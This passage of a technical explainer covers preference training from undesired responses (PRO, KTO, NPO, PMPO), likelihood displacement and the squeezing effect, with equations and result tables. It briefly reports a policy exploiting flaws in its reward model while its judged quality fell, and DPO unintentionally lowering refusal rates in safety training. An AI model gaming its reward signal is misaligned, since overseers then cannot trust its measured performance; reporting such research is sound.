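|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
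| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

Halving λ_D lowered the BBH score most, and doubling it lowered the GSM8K score most. Knowledge and programming scores hardly changed in either case. Equal weights were best on three of the four tests, so these results don't support favouring either label in general.

### Training with 1% of one label

Guo and colleagues first finetuned Pythia-6.9B on the desired responses in Anthropic-HH. Then they made two unbalanced training sets. The mostly undesired set kept every undesired response and 1% of the desired ones, and the mostly desired set did the reverse. They trained the finetuned model for one pass over each set, using KTO and the binary version of PRO. The table gives win rates in percent.

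| Training set | KTO | PRO, default α | PRO, another α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly desired | 48.33 | 48.87 | 50.64 |
| Mostly undesired | 22.56 | 5.57 | 57.21 |

Both methods collapsed at first on the mostly undesired set, where the policy generated meaningless text, but reached win rates of about 48% on the mostly desired set. PRO's win rate on the full dataset was 53.37%. Discarding nearly all the undesired responses lowered it by 4.5 points, while discarding nearly all the desired ones lowered it by almost 48 points.

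The last column shows the effect of strengthening PRO's regularizer, whose strength α is 2.5 by default. When Guo and colleagues raised α to 17.5 on the mostly undesired set, PRO's win rate rose from 5.57% to 57.21%, which is higher than both its score on the full dataset and its best score on the mostly desired set. The labels were the same in both runs, so a lack of information in them cannot have caused the failure.

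### Why imbalance alone does not explain the collapse

A simple explanation for the collapse would be that a hundred bad labels outvoted each good one. But both methods corrected for this.

In PRO, the score of a labelled response is its label minus the average label. With labels of +½ and −½, n_D desired responses and n_U undesired ones, the scores are

$$s_D = \frac{n_U}{n_D+n_U}, \qquad s_U = -\frac{n_D}{n_D+n_U}$$

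Multiplying each score by the number of responses in its class gives the same total for both classes, apart from the sign:

$$n_D\,s_D = n_U\,|s_U| = \frac{n_D\,n_U}{n_D+n_U}$$

With one desired response and a hundred undesired ones, the average label is −0.49. The desired response scores +0.99, and each undesired response scores about −0.0099, for a total of about −0.99 across all hundred.

| Desired : undesired | Score of each desired response | Score of each undesired response | Total for each class |
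|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 100 | +0.50 | −0.50 | ±50 |
| 1 : 100 | +0.99 | −0.0099 | ±0.99 |
| 100 : 1 | +0.0099 | −0.99 | ±0.99 |

Guo and colleagues also reweighted the losses for both PRO and KTO so that the classes counted 1:1. In KTO, a ratio of 1:100 then requires λ_D to be 100 times λ_U. Default weights therefore do not explain KTO's collapse.

The mostly desired run is a useful control because it had the same number of responses, degree of imbalance and total weights as the mostly undesired run. The two runs differed in the direction of the frequent updates. In the mostly undesired run, about a hundred small updates lowered the probability of responses for every large update that raised one. In the mostly desired run, the small, frequent updates raised probabilities and the large, rare ones lowered them. Only the mostly undesired run collapsed, so imbalance alone can't explain the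 collapse, though it may contribute in combination with the direction of the frequent updates.

That combination deserves some attention, because equal totals over the whole dataset do not mean equal totals at each step. If a batch contains 32 responses drawn at random, the chance that it has no desired response at all is

$$\left(\tfrac{100}{101}\right)^{32} \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three quarters of the updates would then only lower probabilities. When a desired response does appear, its weight is a hundred times that of an undesired one. Developers often cap the size of each gradient to prevent abrupt changes; Ethayarajh and colleagues, for example, capped its norm at 10 in the runs behind their recommended settings. Such a cap would shrink the rare, large gradients from desired responses more often than the frequent, small ones from undesired responses, so the two would no longer balance.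 The mostly desired run has the reverse problem, but most of its updates train the model to imitate fluent text.

KTO's totals are also equal only at the start of training, when every implied reward is zero. Later, the S-shaped curve changes each example's influence. With β = 0.1, λ_D = 100 and a reference point of zero, a desired response has a gradient weight of 2.5 at the start. If hundreds of other updates have pushed its implied reward down to −40 nats before training reaches it, its weight is about 0.18, and at −80 nats it is about 0.003.

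The rare desired responses can therefore lose most of their influence before the model trains on them. This cannot fully explain the collapse, because PRO's scores stay fixed during training and PRO did even worse at its default α.

KTO's reference point gives little protection here either. KTO estimates it from mismatched responses in the batch, and at this ratio about 99% of those are undesired. As the policy makes such responses less probable after any prompt, their average implied reward turns negative and KTO replaces it with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the estimate can be too low for this reason. The reference point can then stay at zero while the policy moves far from the reference model.

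### Why alpha helped and beta did not

Both α and β are supposed to limit how far the policy moves, but Guo and colleagues found that α was the one that mattered, and they discuss the difference in an appendix. The form of PRO's loss suggests a reason. Apart from a constant, the loss depends on the policy only through u, the implied reward multiplied by β. The best value of u, if there is one, depends on the scores and α. Changing β only changes how many nats that value corresponds to. If α is so small that the loss keeps falling as the responses move apart, no choice of β will prevent this.

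In the earlier example with one good and one bad response to a prompt, an optimum existed only if α was above about 2.7. The default of 2.5 would therefore be slightly too small, and changing β would not help. With α = 17.5 and β = 0.1, the optimum puts the good response only 2.3 nats above the unseen responses and the bad one 2.3 nats below them. The threshold depends on how often the regularizer samples each kind of response, so it may not be 2.7 in the Pythia experiment.

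A strong regularizer may be especially valuable when most labels are bad. Lowering the probability of an undesired response does not determine which other responses become more likely, and the regularizer limits how much probability can shift to them.

### From the experiment to the general claim

The collapse at the default settings is good evidence that it is harder to train a model stably when most of the data are undesired responses. The conclusion that undesired responses teach a model less requires several more assumptions, and the experiment undermines most of them.

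The first comparison used the same α for both training sets, although it clearly did not suit them equally well. Switching to the best alternative value raised PRO's win rate by 1.8 points on the mostly desired set and by 51.6 points on the mostly undesired set. The first comparison therefore measured how well a default setting transferred to unusual data. After tuning, the order of the two sets reversed.

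A policy can have a low win rate even if it has unlearned the undesired responses. A policy that writes meaningless text, for example, has probably made fluent undesired answers very improbable, along with fluent desired ones. The difficult part was lowering the probability of undesired responses while preserving the model's ability to write good answers. A win rate alone cannot show whether a policy failed to unlearn the undesired responses or lost the ability to write good ones.

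The argument also wrongly assumes that the starting model was neutral between the labels. Guo and colleagues had already finetuned it on the desired responses in Anthropic-HH, including those they later discarded. The model in the mostly undesired run had therefore learned from far more desired responses than the figure of 1% suggests, while the mostly desired run largely repeated responses that the model had already imitated. Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly note that when KTO follows such finetuning, the average implied reward of desired responses may stay flat even if training goes well, because the reference model is hard to improve on.

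Because the model had already learned from desired examples, the results are weaker evidence about which label carries more information. The 57.21% shows that undesired labels can be very useful to such a model, but it does not show that they are worth more than desired ones in general. A fair test of the two labels would need a starting model that had seen neither set of responses, or comparable amounts of both.

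The smaller differences could also be due to chance. Guo and colleagues give one win rate for each setting, without error bars or repeated training runs. If each win rate came from 1,000 independent comparisons, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The lead of 3.8 points over the full dataset would then be less than two standard errors. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

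The choice of α adds more uncertainty. The default of 2.5 was tuned on the Anthropic-HH test set, and 57.21% is the best result from a search over several values. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. Adding desired responses to the mostly undesired set also probably did not make the data worse. More likely, the full-data run could have done better with other settings, or the difference is partly noise.

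None of this undermines the finding of instability. The gap at the default settings was 43 points for PRO and 26 points for KTO, far too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Two methods with different losses also failed on the same data and succeeded on its mirror image. But both failures occurred with a single model and a single dataset, and the successful run with α = 17.5 shows that the instability was avoidable.

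### KTO with a tenth of the desired responses

Ethayarajh and colleagues had run a milder version of this test a year earlier, and KTO did not collapse. To test whether KTO's good results depended on data from preference pairs, they randomly discarded growing shares of the desired responses before training Llama-7B, so that most undesired responses no longer had a better answer to the same prompt. Even with 90% of the desired responses gone, KTO did better than DPO trained on the complete pairs.

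At that point the data had ten undesired responses for every desired one. They set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 13.33, which made the ratio of total weights

$$\frac{13.33 \times 1}{1 \times 10} \approx \frac{4}{3}$$

Desired responses therefore had a third more total weight than undesired ones, whereas Guo and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight. With default weights, the undesired responses would have had ten times the total weight of the desired ones.

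The imbalance was also ten times smaller than in the Pythia experiment. In a random batch of 32, the batch size that Ethayarajh and colleagues used, the chance of having no desired response was about 5%, compared with 73% at a ratio of 1:100, so nearly every update trained the model towards at least one good answer. This may be why KTO remained stable, but the extra weight on desired responses, the different model and the broader mixture of three datasets could also have contributed.

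The Llama result shows that KTO can avoid collapse even when a large majority of the responses are undesired. It is weaker evidence about how much the policy learned from those responses, because DPO barely improved on supervised finetuning in models of this size.

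## Why lowering a response's probability is unstable

Training that mostly lowers probabilities can go wrong in three ways. The log-probability of an undesired response can fall without limit. A bad label gives no information about which responses should become more likely instead. Because similar responses depend on the same parameters, lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of good ones.

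### Log-probability has a ceiling but no floor

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a log-probability cannot exceed 0, but a log-probability has no lower limit. It is −6.9 when the probability is one in a thousand and −13.8 when the probability is one in a million. A loss that keeps falling as the log-probability falls therefore has no minimum.

Lowering a token's probability is unstable partly because the gradient pushes hardest on tokens that the model has almost stopped producing. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. Supervised finetuning raises the log-probability, so this gradient shrinks as training succeeds, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. When training lowers the log-probability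 instead, the gradient's magnitude grows from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01.

The simplest way to lower a response's probability is gradient ascent, which reverses supervised finetuning by minimising the log-probability of undesired text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent quickly moved a model far from its starting point, destroyed its general abilities and left it producing gibberish. The risk-neutral variant of KTO applies similar downward pressure that never weakens, and its score on difficult reasoning tasks fell to 6.1%.

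A regularizer can provide the missing minimum if it is strong enough. PRO shows how strong it has to be. In the form that Guo and colleagues used for binary feedback, the loss for one response is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell(u) = -s\,u + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(u)\bigr)$$

where u is β times the implied reward and s is the response's score. For an undesired response with s = −½, the first term falls by ½ for each unit by which u decreases. The KL term rises, and far from zero it rises by almost α/2 per unit. Both terms are then nearly straight lines, so the steeper one determines what happens to the loss. If α is below 1, the loss falls forever. If α is 2.5, it reaches a minimum at u = −0.85, which is an implied reward of −8.5 nats when β is 0.1.

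For any undesired response, this version of the loss has a minimum when α is greater than 2|s|. Without a regularizer, the loss can fall forever for an undesired response, but not for a desired one, whose probability cannot exceed 1.

Guo and colleagues prove a more general theorem for any number of responses. If the loss had no minimum, there would be a sequence of policies with lower and lower losses, along which the probability of at least one response approached zero. The regularizer grows to infinity along that sequence, so another part of the loss would have to fall even faster. Only the terms for responses with negative scores can do this. Comparing the two rates gives a condition that is sufficient for a minimum to exist:

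$$\alpha > \frac{4\,\hat\mu(y)\,|s(y)|}{\mu(y)\,\mu(\mathcal{Y}^+)}$$

This condition must hold for every undesired response y whose probability could approach zero. μ̂(y) is the response's share of the labelled data, μ(y) is its share of the regularizer's samples, and μ(𝒴⁺) is the total share of the responses that keep a positive probability. The required α is larger when the response has a strongly negative score, or when it is common in the labelled data but rare in the regularizer's samples.

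However, a minimum does not guarantee safe training. The α in the experiments already includes the sampling shares, so it is on a different scale from the α in the general condition and the threshold of 2.7 in the earlier two-response example. On the experimental scale, the default α of 2.5 is always greater than 2|s|, because no score exceeds 1 in absolute value. The policy still collapsed at this setting when only 1% of the desired responses remained, so a missing minimum was probably not the cause.

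### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Each answer has its own logit, and training takes one gradient step of size 1.

| Training step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Penalise C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Penalise A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Reward B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
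| Reward B and penalise C | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Penalising C also makes B less likely, although nobody labelled B. The step lowers C's logit by 0.9 and raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. A goes from twice as likely as B to 2.7 times as likely. After three such steps, the probabilities are about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.001. A has gained 0.29, with 0.10 coming from C and 0.19 from B. If B was the answer users wanted, the bad labels on C have made the model worse.

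This would also happen with very small steps. When training penalises C, another response i becomes more likely only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_C$$

In the example, the threshold on the right side is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, so A gains probability and B loses it. The threshold is higher when a few responses have most of the probability, because the sum of squares is larger, so fewer of the other responses can gain. It is also higher when the penalised response is less likely. If A is penalised instead, the threshold is negative, so both other responses gain.

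Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove that, for a simple softmax classifier, penalising an output makes it less likely and makes the most likely of the other outputs more likely. They also describe how squeezing is stronger when the distribution is already peaked, and stronger when the penalised output was already unlikely. Both trends follow from the inequality above.

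Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain a puzzle in off-policy DPO, where responses are often improbable under the policy to begin with. During training, the desired and undesired responses both became less likely, and so did every similar response they tracked. They conclude that the probability moved to outputs the model already favoured, which could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after training. Longer supervised finetuning before DPO made the decline worse, which fits the explanation if the extra finetuning made the distribution more peaked.

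*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a model with a single softmax layer, so it does not require a large neural network. When training penalised an already improbable class, the squeezing was extreme and the update was nearly zero, with a maximum change of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also analyses a simple classifier and treats each penalty as an ordinary update with a negative learning rate. In both models the features of each input are fixed, whereas training a full language model changes them too.

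The last row of the table shows the effect of a preference pair, which rewards B and penalises C. Rewarding B lowers A's logit by 0.6 and penalising C raises it by 0.6, so A's logit stays the same and B becomes more likely, as intended. For longer responses, the two effects cancel exactly only up to the first token at which the responses differ. After that, the model predicts the next token from two different texts, so each part of the gradient acts on a different set of logits.

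With unpaired data, a prompt that has an undesired response may have no desired one. KTO's weights λ_D and λ_U can balance the two labels over a whole dataset, but not for each prompt. If a prompt has only bad labels, training still raises the probability of whichever unlabelled answer was already most likely.

Penalising an improbable response causes more squeezing than penalising a probable one, but the implied reward does not reflect this difference. Every response starts with an implied reward of zero, so DPO and KTO give an undesired response the same initial weight whether its probability is 0.5 or one in a million. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes a related problem in models that process images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", which are undesired responses that the model already separates well from desired ones but whose gradients DPO does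 not reduce enough.

### Similar responses move together

A real language model has no separate logit for each full response. All responses depend on the same parameters, so a step meant for one affects many others. Ren and Sutherland approximate the effect of training on an example x_u on the predictions for another example x_o by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

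where η is the learning rate. The factor 𝒢 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for the training example. 𝒦 measures how strongly the two examples depend on the same parameters, and 𝒜 converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. In a test with handwritten digits, training on images of the number 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. Lowering a probability can spread in the same way.

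In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied how lowering a response's probability affects preference training. They call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the desired responses falls along with the loss. This is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as the same answer in other words. They call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones.

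Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and require a one-token answer. After one pass of supervised finetuning on the desired tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table shows the largest drop in the desired token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

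| Model | Desired token | Undesired token | Probability of desired token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

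When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to variants of the desired answer, such as "yes" without a capital letter. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. Displacement also occurred without supervised finetuning and with another preference loss. The experiment used only one prompt and one-token responses, so neither long responses nor conflicts between training examples can explain the displacement.

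The table of A, B and C cannot explain this result, because there the pair made B more likely. Unlike the entries in that table, the tokens in a language model do not have independent logits. The model computes a vector from the text so far, called the hidden embedding, and has a fixed-length vector for each token, called the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that these vectors are single numbers and that the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.2 for "Never". To prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction −1 − (−1.2) = +0.2. If the embedding rises by 0.2, the three logits change as follows:

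- "Yes" rises by 0.20.
- "No" falls by 0.20.
- "Never" falls by 0.24.

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, so the loss is lower, but "Yes" has gained the most probability. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for single tokens. The desired token's log-probability tends to fall more when its unembedding is closely aligned with the undesired token's, and tokens whose unembeddings align with the difference between the two gain the most.

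For longer responses, the similarity of their hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_D, H_U\rangle - \|H_D\|^2$$

H_D and H_U are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the desired and undesired responses. A higher score means the responses are more similar in the way that matters for displacement. The theory simplifies by treating hidden embeddings as parameters that training can change freely, so the researchers also tested it on real models.

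Researchers sorted preference pairs by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of desired responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings alone predicted this fall.

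The consequences were more serious in a test of safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models generate two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. DPO should have made the models refuse more often, but it did the opposite:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
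|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers. Refusals fell even though the responses were on-policy, meaning they were sampled from the model itself.

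Absolute labels might avoid much of this problem. A person judging single answers could mark both refusals as good, and training would not lower the probability of either. This advantage disappears if a developer creates binary labels by splitting preference pairs, because one acceptable refusal is then labeled bad. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO and leave open whether likelihood displacement also occurs with it.

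Another proposed cause is an imbalance in DPO's gradient. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Feng and colleagues that attributes the decline to unequal update ratios for the two probabilities. The DPO loss depends on the logarithm of each probability, and the slope of a logarithm is one divided by its argument. The gradients with respect to the two probabilities π_D and π_U therefore satisfy

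$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_U}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_D}\right| = \frac{\pi_D}{\pi_U}$$

If "blue." has probability 0.60 and "green." has probability 0.05, the ratio of their probabilities is 12. A small decrease in the probability of "green." then lowers the DPO loss 12 times as much as an equal increase in the probability of "blue." This ratio grows as training succeeds, so lowering the undesired response's probability becomes increasingly effective at reducing the loss, compared with raising the desired response's probability.

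This imbalance cannot explain displacement by itself. Training changes probabilities indirectly, by adjusting parameters, and the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The same imbalance exists in the example with three independent logits, but the desired response still becomes more likely. The effect on the desired response depends on how the model's parameters connect it to the undesired one.

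### Negative Preference Optimization

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) limits the push of gradient ascent, which is otherwise unbounded. Zhang and colleagues developed it to remove the influence of training examples from a model, which is also called "unlearning". They treat each text to be removed as an undesired response that isn't paired with a desired one.

The derivation starts from the DPO loss and drops the desired response's term. This amounts to fixing its implied reward at zero. With r for the implied reward of the undesired response, the result is

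$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma(-\beta r)\bigr] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Apart from the factor 2/β, this is the undesired half of BCO's loss without the reward shift or prompt weights. The loss can approach zero but never falls below it. Its gradient has the same direction as in gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

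$$W = 2\,\sigma(\beta r)$$

The NPO weight is 1 at the start of training, when r is zero. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.54 when r is −10 nats and to 0.036 when r is −40 nats, so a response that is already very improbable has little further effect on training. KTO's weight shrinks in a similar way. As β approaches zero, the NPO weight stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

The fading weight slows the drift dramatically. Suppose that a step at full weight lowers a response's log-probability by 1 nat. Gradient ascent then needs one step for every nat. For NPO, treating the steps as a continuous process gives the number needed to reach an implied reward of −R nats:

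$$t = \frac{e^{\beta R} + \beta R - 1}{2\beta}$$

| Implied reward (nats) | Gradient ascent steps | NPO steps, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 40 | 288 |
| −80 | 80 | about 14,900 |
| −120 | 120 | about 814,000 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. This is why they call NPO's progress towards collapse exponentially slower.

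The theorem assumes that the examples to remove are almost unrelated to one another and that there are no more of them than input dimensions. It therefore leaves out most of the interference between similar responses that share parameters. It also measures distance by how much the model's logits change on the examples being removed, so it does not show that the model keeps its other abilities.

The main experiments used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Zhang and colleagues first finetuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. They compared the result with a model that had never trained on those authors. They measured success by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models, and counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

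When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. Stopping early could limit the damage, but the best time to stop varied from case to case. When the task was to forget 5%, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss (ordinary supervised training on data the model should remember) passed it while keeping most of the model's general ability. DPO and KTO were among the methods that failed at 10%.

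With a heavier retain loss, NPO also passed the test when the model had to forget 50% or 90% of the data. These results are good evidence that the fading weight helps prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that the model has forgotten as completely as a retrained one, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference. Each comparison also used one kind of model and invented biographies, not the bad answers that users report.

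NPO has two weaknesses because it uses the implied reward. At the start of training, it gives every example a weight of 1, even if the response is already improbable, so its first update is identical to gradient ascent. As in KTO, the weight also shrinks sooner for long responses, because their implied reward adds up over more tokens. SimNPO, a later variant, addresses both problems by replacing the implied reward with the average log-probability per token, which also removes the need for a reference model.

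### What the remedies cost

A fading weight, or saturation, needs no desired responses and little computation beyond the reference model. But it only weakens the push against undesired responses and does not direct the removed probability towards good answers. In the three-answer example, a smaller penalty on C would still favour A over B. Saturation can also stop training too early, when an undesired response's probability has fallen a lot but is still too high.

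A regularizer gives training a stopping point, but it also limits changes the developer wants. For an undesired response with a score of −½ in PRO and β = 0.1, raising α from 2.5 to 10 moves the loss minimum from −8.5 to −2.0 nats. The response then keeps 13% of its original probability instead of 0.02%, which may be acceptable if the response is clumsy but not if it is dangerous.

PRO's regularizer also controls unlabelled responses less in practice than in theory. Guo and colleagues use one "hyper response" to stand for all unlabelled responses, and in all their reported experiments they set its implied reward to zero. The regularizer therefore keeps labelled responses near their original probabilities, but it does not depend on which unlabelled responses gain probability.

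Desired examples can direct the probability to specific good answers. In the TOFU experiments, adding the retain loss improved general ability and, more surprisingly, forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserved the form of a normal answer while NPO removed the facts. Forget quality rose as the weight of the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, then fell between 2 and 5, while general ability kept improving. Removing more data required a larger weight, 5 for half of the data and 12 for 90%.

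This remedy requires good responses, which a thumbs-down does not provide. Training on them also adds computation to each step and may be less effective than using better data. In the refusal experiment, adding supervised finetuning on desired responses prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Filtering therefore meant discarding at least 85% of the data. The score also requires pairs, so it cannot directly select single labelled responses.

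Newer methods try to reduce only the harmful updates. *Gradient-Gated DPO* detects undesired responses that are already improbable and lowers the effective learning rate for them. This restored stable updates in the paper's simple softmax model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a score for each token that can identify harmful tokens before an update. Both address the fact that a response can have an implied reward near zero even when its probability is very small.

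Selective methods are attractive because never lowering the probability of undesired responses could lose something useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's loss into one part that raises the probability of desired responses and another that lowers the probability of undesired ones. Early in training, the second part restrained the changes from the first. Later it began to affect the model's behaviour on data unlike the training set, and the paper suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than supervised finetuning.

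## When learning from undesired responses alone works

Training on undesired responses alone can improve a policy, but only if something directs the probability taken from those responses towards good answers. In the successful experiments, either a penalty kept the policy close to a reference model, or the policy already gave good answers fairly often and trained on its own recent mistakes.

Even the mostly undesired set of Guo and colleagues included 1% of the desired responses. Other researchers have removed them all, and their results seem to depend on four conditions:

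- how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model
- whether the policy still produces the undesired responses
- whether good alternatives already have substantial probability
- whether a bad label records a verified error or an opinion

Experiments have tested the first three, though rarely one at a time. The importance of the fourth is an inference.

### Where the KL penalty comes from

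Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive separate training terms for desired and undesired responses from a single goal, which is to maximise the probability that the policy's response is good. They call their method PMPO. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure with two alternating steps. The first step keeps only the good part of the reference model's distribution:

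$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x,y)}{1-b}$$

Here b is the share of the reference model's responses to the prompt that are bad. The second step trains the policy to imitate q by maximising the average of log π_θ(y|x). If every response has a fixed label, this is supervised finetuning on desired responses. The second step needs no KL penalty, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero and the best policy is q.

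To use undesired responses, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace p(good) with 1 − p(bad). The same objective then becomes, up to constants,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y_U}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_U \mid x)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The first term lowers the probability of undesired responses. The KL term comes from the "1" in 1 − p(bad), which stands for all the reference model's responses before the bad ones are subtracted. Its direction is the reverse of the KL penalty in RLHF, so it mainly punishes the policy for abandoning responses that the reference model gives. In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/b with a constant β and combine the two kinds of feedback:

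$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y_D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid x)\right] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y_U}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_U \mid x)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The weight α sets the balance between desired and undesired responses. Both α and β have different meanings here than in PRO and DPO.

The model from the earlier example gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If only C is bad, b is 0.1 and the derivation gives β = 10. The table shows where training on C alone would end if each answer had its own logit.

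| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 10, C disappears and A remains twice as likely as B. Supervised finetuning on samples of A and B would produce the same probabilities. With a weaker penalty, probability shifts from B to A, and at β = 1 or below A has all of it, although nobody labelled B bad.

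The phrase "undesired responses alone" is slightly misleading because the KL penalty has the same effect as imitating a large set of unlabelled responses from the reference model. Training on the bad labels then removes some of those responses, but any bad response that nobody labelled remains.

### Results with one kind of label or both

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO with desired responses only, undesired responses only, and both. In most experiments, they sampled four actions or responses at a time from the policy and used a scoring function to label the best two good and the other two bad. With half of them labeled bad, the derivation gives β = 2, which was also the default for the undesired-only runs.

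On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, the undesired-only version performed well with the penalty but could collapse quickly without it. It needed β above 1 to learn effectively, while the desired-only version was insensitive to β between 0 and 2. With both kinds of feedback, the best results on every task required β above 0.5.

Bad labels helped most when a robot arm had to stack objects. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had 140,000 recorded episodes and used a learned value function to label steps in the first 40,000, which contained few good examples.

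| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Desired steps only | 27 |
| Imitation and desired steps | 26 |
| Imitation and undesired steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Imitation serves as the KL penalty here. Imitation alone copied many failures, and the policy learned from the bad labels to avoid those failures. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

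They also trained Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on 500,000 chat prompts. A reward model ranked four fresh responses to each prompt. The policy learned from undesired responses alone when β was above 1, though more slowly than from desired and undesired responses together. The policy trained on both was the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Its reward kept rising, but GPT-4 began to judge its answers less favourably partway through training.

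*Negating Negatives* (2024) introduced an earlier method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, that also uses the model's own text in place of missing desired responses. The method contrasts responses that humans labeled as undesired with responses that the model generates during training. In one ablation, the researchers trained with only the undesired term of DPO for the first 200 steps and then restored the desired term. They suspect that removing the desired responses seriously weakened the loss's ability to model rewards.

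### Wrong answers to mathematical problems

The most striking results from training on undesired responses come from mathematical reasoning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. One version trained only on the correct answers and another only on the incorrect ones.

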